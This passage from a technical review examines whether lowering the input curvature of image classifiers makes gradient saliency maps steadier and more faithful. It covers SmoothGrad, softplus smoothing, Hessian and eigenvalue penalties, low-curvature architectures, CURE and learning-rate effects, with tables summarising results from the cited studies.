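(the $e$ at the base of each power is Euler's number). The probability that such a variable falls below $t$ is $1/(1+\exp(-\beta t))$, which is the slope of $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta$ at $t$. Inserting $t=w\cdot x/\|w\|$ gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big]=\frac{w}{1+\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\beta}{\|w\|}\,w\cdot x\big)}=\nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x),$$

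which is the theorem.

The logistic density is close to a normal density with standard deviation $1.74/\beta$. If SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise of that size, the unit's smoothed slope differs from the softplus slope by less than 0.015 everywhere. The published proof has a small gap because it assumes independent logistic noise for each pixel and then treats $e$ as logistic too, which is true only if $w$ has a single non-zero weight. With many pixels of similar weight, $e$ is nearly normal, so the equality becomes a good approximation.

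A single unit has flat level sets, and its gradient always points along $w$. Smoothing makes the gradient's length rise gradually from zero to $\|w\|$ instead of jumping, but does not change its direction. The theorem is therefore about the length of the gradient and does not by itself show that SmoothGrad reduces bending.

The gradient can change direction when the network adds up several units with different weight directions. With one hidden layer, averaging the sum is the same as averaging each unit and then adding, so SmoothGrad in effect gives each unit $j$ its own softplus with parameter $\beta/\|w_j\|$. Each unit's contribution to the gradient then grows gradually, so the gradient turns gradually. In the ReLU version of the earlier worked example, $x_2+\max(0,x_1)$, the gradient turned by 45 degrees. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 reduced this to 31 degrees, and softplus with the matching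 $\beta$ of 17.4 reduced it to 32.

β-smoothing applies the same $\beta$ to every unit, so the two methods agree only if all the weight vectors have the same length. For $\beta=0.8$, the matching noise is about 2.2 per pixel when $\|w\|=1$ and 0.11 when $\|w\|=20$. In deeper networks the noise passes through earlier ReLUs and the argument breaks down. For those, Dombrowski and colleagues claim only that the two kinds of map look similar.

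### A stable map of a different function

A reviewer of the paper by Dombrowski and colleagues asked in what sense the explanation still explains the original network if we change the activations.

The two-feature network from the previous section, $3\max(0,\,2u+x_2)$ with $u=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$, shows how fragile gradient explanations can be. Where $0<x_1<x_2$, the output does not depend on the first feature. The table gives the share of importance the gradient assigns to the first feature at one input on each side of the kink at $x_1=x_2$.

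| Function explained | At $(0.8,\,0.2)$ | At $(0.2,\,0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 67% | 0% |
| Softplus copy, $\beta=10$ | 67% | 0.5% |
| Softplus copy, $\beta=0.8$ | 84% | 76% |

The map for $\beta=0.8$ is very stable, but it misrepresents the deployed network at the second input. With $\beta=10$ the map is accurate at both inputs, because they lie well away from the kink, and it still changes smoothly for inputs near the kink.

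As $\beta$ goes to zero, every image ends up with the same map in a network without max-pooling, so no attack can change the map. Since $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\mathrm{softplus}_1(\beta z)/\beta$, the gradient of the smoothed copy at $x$ equals the gradient of the $\beta=1$ copy at $\beta x$, with all biases multiplied by $\beta$. The input $\beta x$ and the scaled biases both go to zero, so the limit doesn't depend on $x$.

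The usual reply, that mild smoothing stays close to the original, is true for large enough $\beta$, but no single value counts as mild for every network. If a unit's input is 20, softplus with $\beta=0.8$ behaves almost exactly like ReLU. If the input is 0.5, the slope of softplus is only about 0.6, compared with 1 for ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues had to use values of $\beta$ from 30 to 300 in their attack on DenseNet-121, because with smaller values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map. The recommended value of around one is therefore far from mild for that network. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues also noted that replacing activations can degrade a network's performance.

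### Evidence on faithfulness

Dombrowski and colleagues' best evidence for the smoothed maps is a pixel-flipping test. The test ranks an image's pixels by their score in the map, sets them to zero starting with the highest, and measures how quickly the network's accuracy falls. A fast fall means that the highest-scoring pixels mattered. Dombrowski and colleagues report that on the complete ImageNet validation set, the β-smoothed gradient did better than the plain gradient and about as well as SmoothGrad. A map that was the same for every image would be unlikely to do as well.

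The test has known weaknesses. Images with many blacked-out pixels are unlike the training data, and the result depends on the replacement value and the order of removal. The test also measures the effect of large changes to an image, whereas a gradient describes the effect of tiny ones. I think this difference explains much of the disagreement in this literature, because "faithful" has no meaning until one specifies which inputs it covers.

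*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, describes measures of how far an explanation's predictions are from the model's over a set of inputs of interest. For inputs extremely close to the image, no explanation predicts the model's output better than the plain gradient. Farther away, averaging gradients can help, as it did in Torop and colleagues' test, where SmoothGrad predicted the logits at nearby inputs far better than the plain gradient.

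Infidelity is the error in using an explanation to predict how the output responds to a chosen kind of perturbation. According to *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), moderate kernel smoothing lowers both this error and the explanation's sensitivity to small input changes. The smoothing must be moderate because sensitivity is lowest when the explanation is the same for every image.

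*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that composing a model with a smoothing kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, and that with SmoothGrad this can make them less faithful. Experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures support these results. The "free" case in the title is a model that is already robust, so its explanations need no smoothing. The proof of the trade-off concerns SmoothGrad, so it applies to β-smoothing only to the extent that the two methods agree.

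Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested how stable saliency maps are when the training data changes. They trained networks on two disjoint parts of ImageNet and compared the maps for the same image. SmoothGrad's maps agreed better between the networks than plain gradients did, but they were further from the plain gradient of the network being explained, and more noise increases that distance. This is a drawback only if the plain gradient is the right explanation, which is disputed.

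### Measuring the gap with frequencies

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, put numbers on both sides of the trade. They treat a map as a picture and ask how much fine grain it contains. After converting the pixel scores to ranks, they compute the map's power spectrum, which gives the strength of each spatial frequency, and normalise it so that it sums to one. The average frequency under this spectrum is the map's *expected frequency*:

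$$\mathrm{EF}=\int\omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

A grainy map has a high expected frequency and a smooth map a low one. The *explanation gap* is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of a method's map and that of the plain gradient, and it serves as a stand-in for unfaithfulness. The table shows averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by $10^4$, with the gap in brackets. The two small convolutional networks were trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the softplus network used softplus throughout training. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are pre-trained ImageNet models.

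| Method | ReLU network | Softplus network, $\beta=0.9$ | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |

SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency of the small ReLU network's maps by about 27% and of ResNet-50's maps by only 6%, and it barely changes the transformer's. The effect of smoothing on an explanation therefore depends heavily on the network, and the small ReLU network is an unfavourable case.

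A large gap proves that the map has changed, but a map can also change without producing a gap, because shifting or rotating it doesn't alter its expected frequency. An attack could therefore move all the importance from a dog to the sky without being noticed. Expected frequency also doesn't measure fragility, because Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't perturb any images to get these figures. A linear model with random weights, for example, has an extremely grainy map that no perturbation of the image can change.

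### Does any blurring help?

β-smoothing stabilised LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Pattern Attribution as well as the gradient, although the geodesic theorem says nothing about those three. Dombrowski and colleagues take this as a hint that a similar theorem holds for them. A less flattering reading is that almost any blurring steadies almost any map, and that curvature has little to do with it.

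Some evidence supports that reading. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested MeTFA, which smooths the output of any attribution method roughly as a median does, without changing the network. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on traditional measures and clearly raised it on measures that allow for perturbations. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats SmoothGrad as one member of a large family of methods, in which other kernels can replace the Gaussian, and builds five such kernels.

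For gradient explanations, however, it is hard to tell whether smoothing helps by lowering curvature or simply by blurring the map. SmoothGrad's map is the gradient of a blurred function with a limited Hessian, so blurring over inputs lowers curvature. Averaging each pixel's score with its neighbours' blurs the finished map without changing the function. If this steadied the maps as much as β-smoothing does, with the same pixel-flipping performance, there would be much less reason to credit lower curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues compared β-smoothing only with SmoothGrad, which also lowers curvature, so their experiments cannot distinguish the two effects.

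## Experiments that penalise curvature during training

β-smoothing gives a map of a softened copy of the network. If training keeps the curvature low instead, the map is the exact gradient of the network that makes the prediction. Such training also tests the geometric account more directly, since researchers can lower the curvature by different amounts and see whether the maps become steadier. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 tried this with convolutional networks and 32-by-32-pixel images.

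### Weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty

In their 2020 study, Dombrowski and colleagues trained 145 versions of one network on CIFAR-10, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They combined five strengths of weight decay with five activations, namely ReLU and softplus with $\beta$ equal to 10, 5, 1 or 0.5. They also trained every softplus version with six strengths of a penalty on the input Hessian, which changes the training loss to

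$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_{x}\|H(x)\|_F^2.$$

Here $\mathcal L_0$ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the training images, and $\zeta$ ranges from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$. The ReLU networks were trained without the penalty because their Hessian is zero at almost every image.

To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and computed the PCC between the maps before and after. Their highest noise level, 0.025, is a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, or about six brightness steps. The next table shows the results of adding the three measures one at a time, with a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, $\beta=10$ and $\zeta=10^{-6}$.

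| Network | Test accuracy | PCC of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| with weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| with softplus as well | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| with the Hessian penalty as well | 88.2% | 0.73 |

The Hessian penalty accounts for more than half of the gain and lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. The final network is still more accurate than the first because of weight decay.

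The other explanation methods became steadier too.

| Explanation method | PCC, first network | PCC, final network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients contain the gradient, so we would expect them to benefit. The Hessian bounds don't cover the last two methods, which were fairly stable to begin with. Their stability isn't necessarily a strength, because a map that doesn't depend on much of the model could be stable for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues left Guided Backpropagation out of their experiments because it may not be sensitive to the model.

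Softplus with $\beta=10$ helped mainly against weak noise. Without weight decay, using it instead of ReLU raised the PCC from 0.73 to 0.81 at noise level 0.005, but only from 0.32 to 0.34 at level 0.025. This fits the earlier picture, in which softplus spreads the kink over a limited width, because a large enough step still crosses the whole bend. With $\beta=1$ the bends are wider, and the PCC at level 0.025 was 0.61.

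### Estimating the Hessian norm from one random vector

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so computing its full Hessian takes 3,072 backward passes, which is far too many to repeat at every training step. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm instead. They draw a vector $v$ of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution and proceed as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla g(x)$ with an ordinary backward pass.
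2. Take its dot product with $v$, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input. The result is $Hv$, because $v$ does not depend on $x$.
4. Use the squared length of $Hv$ as the estimate of $\|H\|_F^2$.

The estimate is right on average because the product $v_jv_k$ has mean 1 if $j=k$ and mean 0 otherwise:

$$\mathbb E\,\|Hv\|^2=\sum_i\sum_{j,k}H_{ij}H_{ik}\,\mathbb E[v_jv_k]=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2=\|H\|_F^2.$$

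The two-neuron softplus network from earlier has the Hessian $2.5\,\mathrm{Id}$ at the origin, with a squared Frobenius norm of 12.5. Drawing $v=(1.2,\,-0.5)$ gives an estimate of 10.6, and $v=(0.3,\,1.4)$ gives 12.8.

In high dimensions the errors can be much smaller. Dombrowski and colleagues found that an estimate from a single draw was off from the true Hessian norm by only about 6%, so they used one draw per image. If the network's output curved in only one direction, a single draw would typically be off by about half. An error of 6% implies that the curvature is spread over something like a hundred directions.

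### How much curvature had to fall

The clearest series in the grid has no weight decay and keeps $\beta$ at 10, so only the penalty varies. The PCC is again for gradient maps at noise level 0.025.

| $\zeta$ | Test accuracy | Hessian norm | Average weight norm | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 504 | 30.0 | 0.34 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 85.7% | 57 | 24.7 | 0.60 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 85.7% | 21 | 22.5 | 0.73 |
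| $10^{-5}$ | 85.6% | 8.5 | 20.6 | 0.84 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 84.1% | 3.2 | 19.1 | 0.90 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 82.4% | 1.2 | 17.9 | 0.94 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 80.1% | 0.4 | 17.1 | 0.94 |

Up to $\zeta=10^{-5}$, the Hessian norm falls by a factor of about 60 and the PCC rises by half a point, with no loss of accuracy. The network evidently didn't need much of its curvature to classify the test images. At larger values of $\zeta$, gains in stability come with a loss of accuracy, and the last increase reduces the norm by almost two thirds without making the maps any more stable.

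One possible reason for the plateau is that these networks also contain two max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of four neighbouring values. When a different value becomes the largest, the gradient jumps, even if every activation is smooth. The Hessian does not capture these jumps, for the same reason that it does not capture ReLU kinks, so the penalty does not directly reduce them.

Heavy weight decay combined with very smooth activations also produces stable maps, but it lowers accuracy much more. With a weight decay of 0.01 and $\beta=0.5$, the PCC reached 0.89 and accuracy dropped to 72.0%, compared with 85.6% for the unregularised softplus network.

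Dombrowski and colleagues trained each combination only once, and at least one run seems to have gone wrong. With a weight decay of 0.01 and $\beta=10$, accuracy was 80.4% without the penalty, 64.4% with $\zeta=10^{-7}$ and 79.8% with $\zeta=10^{-6}$. I would give little weight to differences of a few hundredths between single networks, but the trend across the table is far larger.

### Random noise is a mild opponent

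Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but the noise is random rather than chosen to disturb the explanation. The appendices repeat the tests with two other kinds of random noise and contain no attacks.

Laplace noise gave much the same results as Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels black or white, reduced the benefit of softplus and of the Hessian penalty. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the lowest level, which alters three pixels, typically moves the image by 1.5 or more, over five times as far as Gaussian noise of the same level. The Hessian at the original image is less informative about changes that large.

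Training with the penalty also, in effect, prepares the network for a small-noise version of the noise test later used to evaluate it. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ can be written as $\sigma v$, with $v$ as in the estimator, so to first order it changes the gradient by $\sigma Hv$. The mean squared change is $\sigma^2\|H\|_F^2$, which is the penalised quantity times a constant.

The effect of an attack depends on the spectral norm instead. A random step of length $r$ typically changes the gradient by $r\|H\|_F/\sqrt{3072}$, while a step in the worst direction changes it by $r\|H\|_2$. If all the curvature lay in one direction, the attacker's step would change the gradient 55 times as much as a random step. If the curvature were spread over about a hundred directions, as the 6% error suggests, the ratio would still be at least roughly five. The penalty restrains an attacker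 because the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm, but we can't infer the PCC under attack from a PCC of 0.84 under noise.

### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

Wang and colleagues tested their networks with attacks. Their 2020 method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), penalises curvature in the worst direction by adding a multiple of the input Hessian's largest eigenvalue to the training loss. They keep ReLU and use the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. Inside a linear region, the formula of Singla and colleagues gives this Hessian as $\tilde H=J^\top A\,J$, where $J$ holds the logit gradients and $A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ depends only on the class probabilities.

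For a CIFAR-10 image, $\tilde H$ is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, but it has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues because there are ten classes. Wang and colleagues write $A$ as $MM^\top$, which gives $\tilde H=BB^\top$ with $B=J^\top M$. They can therefore compute the non-zero eigenvalues from $B^\top B$, which has the same ones but is only 10 by 10.

They trained a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10. They then attacked the maps of 500 images with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, using $k=20$, and with the 2019 attack that copies another image's map. The maps labelled "Saliency Map" in their results are Gradient×Input maps. For comparison, they used adversarial training and IG-NORM, which penalises changes in the Integrated Gradients map under a worst-case perturbation.

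The table shows averages over perturbation limits from 2 to 16 brightness steps per pixel. Wang and colleagues report the area under a curve plotted against the logarithm of the limit, and each average is that area divided by the width of the logarithmic range. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two maps. Lower cosine distances and higher Spearman's rank correlations are better.

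| Training | Cosine distance, top-k | Cosine distance, copying | Rank correlation, top-k | Rank correlation, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

SSR reduced the cosine distance by 36% for one attack and 43% for the other. IG-NORM scored far better, but its maps may be steady because the network learned little: it reached only 49.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training. SSR was the fastest of the three, taking 0.18 hours per pass through the training data, compared with 0.24 for adversarial training and 0.44 for IG-NORM. Tripling the SSR penalty lowered training accuracy to 62% and did not improve stability on every measure.

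The comparison with adversarial training is unfair, though, because the training images were barely perturbed. Wang and colleagues trained on pixel values from 0 to 255 and limited the adversarial perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.25. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that changes each one by less than 1/200 of a brightness step. They mention that adversarial training did much better when pixel values ran from 0 to 1, where a length of 0.25 is 255 times larger relative to the pixel range.

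Their own ImageNet results also support this. On a published ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained adversarially, with changes limited to 8 brightness steps per pixel, the attacks produced an average cosine distance of about 0.1, compared with 0.31 on the ordinary ResNet-50. They did not test SSR on ImageNet.

A deeper problem is that training can lower the curvature SSR penalises without changing the rescaled gradient map. In the earlier two-class example, the only non-zero eigenvalue of $\tilde H$ is $p_1(1-p_1)\|v\|^2$, where $v$ is the difference between the logit gradients and $p_1$ is the probability of the predicted class. Training can lower this eigenvalue by making the logits less steep or the prediction more confident. With $\|v\|=10$ and $p_1=0.9$, the eigenvalue is 9. Halving $v$ at the same confidence reduces it to 2.25, and raising $p_1$ to 0.99 with the original $v$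 reduces it to about 1. Neither change alters the direction of $v$, so the rescaled map stays the same.

With ten classes, the penalty has some direct effect on the map's direction, and smaller logit gradients may also come with smaller jumps at the kinks. SSR made the maps steadier under attack, but the attacks don't show that it did so by lowering the curvature of a class score.

### Low curvature by design

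Penalising the Hessian at training images doesn't guarantee low curvature elsewhere, and it adds computation to each training step. Srinivas and colleagues proposed in 2022 to limit normalised curvature everywhere by building the network from layers of limited curvature and slope. Their bound is the sum of each layer's curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. Linear layers have no curvature, so the method needs to control only how sharply the activations bend and how steep the linear layers are.

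**Centred softplus.** Ordinary softplus bends gently when $\beta$ is small, but its value at zero is $(\log 2)/\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. Stacking $n$ of them makes it worse, since the output at zero becomes $\log(n+1)/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ and 18 layers, that is about 29. Srinivas and colleagues subtract the offset:

$$s_0(z)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{\beta z}}{2}.$$

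This function is zero at $z=0$ for every $\beta$. It approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows and the straight line $z/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. Each activation layer learns its own $\beta$ during training, and a penalty pushes $\beta$ down.

**Spectral normalisation** divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the layer cannot stretch any vector. For convolutions, it estimates the norm of the full linear map by repeated multiplication. In principle, this stops a network from offsetting a small $\beta$ with larger weights in the first layer, a problem described earlier in the report.

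**Lipschitz batch normalisation.** Batch normalisation divides each unit's values by their standard deviation, so it stretches those values a lot when the standard deviation is small. When Srinivas and colleagues forced the largest stretching factor down to 1, training tended to diverge or never began to make progress. They therefore let each layer learn its own cap, $\gamma$, and add a penalty that pushes $\gamma$ towards 1.

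The complete penalty is

$$\lambda_\beta\sum_i\beta_i+\lambda_\gamma\sum_j\log\gamma_j,$$

with $\lambda_\beta=10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_\gamma=10^{-5}$. It requires no second derivatives. If it reached zero, the network would be linear.

The main experiments used ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table gives results on test images, averaged over two runs. GradReg penalises the length of the loss gradient, and CURE penalises an estimate of curvature computed from gradients at neighbouring points.

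| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| GradReg | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with GradReg | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

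The low-curvature design cut normalised curvature to about a quarter, and adding GradReg cut it to less than a tenth, with almost no loss of accuracy. The combination also reduced curvature by a factor of three to five on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and with VGG-11, another convolutional network.

But softplus with weight decay, a recipe Srinivas and colleagues took from Dombrowski and colleagues, does just as well as the full design and adds no training time. In Srinivas and colleagues' ablations, the centred softplus alone gave a curvature of 57, lower than all three components together. Limiting only batch normalisation gave 66, and spectral normalisation alone gave 359, higher than standard training. So the weight loophole didn't matter for ResNet-18 once its activations were smooth, and the component that needs the most compute had no measurable benefit. Srinivas and colleagues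 keep it because other architectures might behave differently.

The figure of 271 also warrants some caution. The standard network used softplus with $\beta=1000$ in place of ReLU, and at such a high $\beta$ a few images very near a kink may dominate the average. The two runs also differed considerably, with a reported spread of 75.

Srinivas and colleagues tested gradient stability without relying on a computed Hessian. They added random noise with lengths from 0.001 to 0.1 and measured how much the gradient of the loss changed relative to its own length. The gradient of the low-curvature network with GradReg changed about a tenth as much as that of the standard network, in line with the ratio of their curvatures.

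These steps are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of length 0.1 changes each value by about half a brightness level. The strongest noise in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests was about 14 times as long. The measure also includes changes in the gradient's length, which disappear when a map is rescaled.

### Separating curvature from its side effects

Smaller weights are the most obvious alternative explanation for the steadier maps, since a curvature penalty can also shrink the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues report that the Hessian penalty reduced weight norms only minimally. That is true for networks that already had weight decay, but in the series without it, the average norm was 31% lower at $\zeta=10^{-5}$. Shrinking the weights in all six layers of a ReLU-like network by 31% could reduce its output, and with it the Hessian, about tenfold without changing the rescaled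 map.

A cleaner comparison uses $\beta=5$ and a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$. With these settings, a penalty of $10^{-6}$ reduced the Hessian norm from 59.6 to 16.7 and raised the PCC from 0.53 to 0.73, while the weight norm fell by only 5% and accuracy by half a point. By the same scaling argument, the smaller weights could account for a drop of about 27% in the Hessian norm, but it fell by 72%.

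Two networks in the grid, both trained without weight decay, reached nearly the same Hessian norm by different methods. The one with $\beta=1$ and no penalty had a norm of 59 and a PCC of 0.61, while the one with $\beta=10$ and the weakest penalty had a norm of 57 and a PCC of 0.60. We wouldn't expect such close agreement if stability came from a side effect of one method, although this is only one pair.

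Weight decay is an exception to the pattern. A network with $\beta=10$ and a weight decay of 0.005 had a Hessian norm of 9.5 and a PCC of 0.64. Without weight decay but with $\zeta=10^{-5}$, the norm was similar, at 8.5, but the PCC was 0.84. The two accuracies were within a point of each other. Weight decay probably shortened the gradient too, so a Hessian of similar norm could turn it further. Dombrowski and colleagues did not report gradient lengths, so we can't check.

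Normalised curvature should deal with this problem, and the results for the low-curvature network partly address it. Its gradients were slightly longer than those of the standard network, so its lower curvature isn't merely the result of a gentler slope. Its predictions were also hardly more robust. Under attacks of length 0.1, it classified 39.7% of images correctly, compared with 37.6% for the standard network and 61.1% for GradReg.

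Srinivas and colleagues normalise the curvature of the loss, however, and the result still depends on how steep the logits are. In the two-class case, the normalised curvature inside a linear region is $p_1\|v\|$, which halves if the logits become half as steep at the same confidence. GradReg can therefore lower normalised curvature without making the logits more linear, and Srinivas and colleagues attribute part of its effect to the dependence of the loss Hessian on the logit gradients.

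The two-class case may also explain why, for their standard network, gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by only 2.5%. The gradient and Hessian of the loss both contain the factor $1-p_1$, which is usually smaller on training images. This factor cancels in the ratio that defines normalised curvature.

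For very short steps in a smooth network, the change in the gradient is $H\delta$ almost by definition, so a smaller Hessian relative to the gradient must give a steadier map. The experiments are more informative about longer steps, where the Hessian at one image may not describe the curvature along the whole step. Dombrowski and colleagues' results support the geometric account there, since the maps kept becoming steadier under noise of several brightness steps per pixel. However, a penalised network may also have learned to use different features from an ordinary one, perhaps broad shapes instead of fine texture, and those features might make the maps steadier at these distances for reasons other than curvature. None of the three studies compared the features.

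Attacks on the explanation maps are a harder test than noise, and the studies cover them incompletely. Dombrowski and colleagues lowered the curvature of the class score but tested the maps only with noise. Srinivas and colleagues attacked only the predictions. Wang and colleagues attacked the maps, but their penalty does not account for the kinks at which a ReLU network's gradient jumps.

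## Experiments that lower curvature through the training procedure

Penalising curvature directly requires computing extra derivatives at every training step. Adversarial training lowers input curvature as a side effect. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues argued that a large learning rate also lowers it without extra computation.

### Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and continued training them on adversarial images for 20 and 10 epochs. At 100 test images, they compared the input Hessian of the loss $\ell$ before and after. They approximated its product with a direction $z$ by comparing gradients at two nearby inputs:

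$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

An exact second derivative misses the kinks of a ReLU network, but this approximation captures any kink between $x$ and $x+hz$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the eigenvalues only in plots. Before adversarial training, a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. The scale of the CIFAR-10 plot runs from −2 to 4 for the ordinary network and from −0.04 to 0.06 after adversarial training, so the largest eigenvalue seems to have fallen by a factor of roughly fifty.

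The attack results also suggest that adversarial training made the loss more linear over the distance of a real perturbation. With changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel, the ordinary network classified 38% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 61% and 57%. Extra steps help an attacker mainly when the gradient changes along the way, so the small gap implies that the gradient kept much the same direction.

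Part of the fall in the eigenvalues comes from shorter gradients. In the measurements by Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training more than halved the length of the loss gradient and cut normalised curvature to about a quarter. The remaining curvature also matters less for a rescaled map, because the average cosine between the gradient and the Hessian's top eigenvector rose from 0.43 to 0.90. A step along that eigenvector therefore mostly changed the gradient's length. The part of the change at right angles to the gradient, which can turn it, fell from about 90% to about 44% of the change's size.

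### Recovering robustness with a penalty

Adversarial training might make predictions robust for a reason other than the lower curvature it produces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues addressed this possibility with a bound and an experiment.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, and $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the prediction. If the loss is quadratic nearby, a step of length $r$ raises it by at most $\|g\|r+\tfrac12\nu r^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $r$ shows that the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

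$$\|r^*\|\ge\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\|=c=1$, the attacker has to move a distance of at least 1 if the loss is linear, but possibly only 0.5 if $\nu=4$.

They continued training ordinary networks for 20 epochs with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial images. This is the CURE method from the earlier comparison with low-curvature networks. It penalises $\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$, where $z$ is the gradient's sign vector scaled to length one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

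| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unperturbed | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unperturbed | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The CURE penalty recovered 83% to 90% of the robustness that adversarial training gives. The result for the wider network held up against attacks of 40 and 100 steps and against an attack that doesn't use gradients, so CURE did not merely hide useful gradients from the attacker.

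But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because a network can also lower this penalty by making all its gradients shorter. In Srinivas and colleagues' tests, CURE more than halved the length of the loss gradient, and the bound above implies that a shorter gradient alone makes predictions harder to change.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested only the robustness of predictions, which doesn't guarantee stable explanation maps. Their penalty compares gradients along a direction in which the loss rises steeply, whereas an attack on an explanation map is designed to keep the output roughly constant.

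### Large learning rates and flat minima

Mehrpanah and colleagues start with the curvature of the training loss as a function of the weights. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient of this loss from the weights. Suppose that, along some direction, the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance from the minimum. Each step then multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\lambda=3$, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. With $\lambda=5$, the factor is −1.5, so they move further away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most $2/\eta$.

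Networks tend to reach this limit during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained several architectures and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian. It rose to $2/\eta$ and then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. They used the whole training set for every step, which practitioners almost never do.

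Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples per step, limits curvature more strictly than full-batch gradient descent. Wu and Su (2023) proved in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that if SGD is stable at a minimum, the trace of the weight Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) is at most $2/\eta$. For example, suppose each of $n$ training examples has a loss with curvature $a$ in its own direction, perpendicular to the others. A step on one example multiplies the error in its direction by $1-\eta a$, so stability requires that $a$ not exceed $2/\eta$. The average loss has curvature $a/n$ in each of the $n$ directions, so its trace is $a$. Full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue, $a/n$, and would allow $a$ to be $n$ times larger.

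### From the weights to the input

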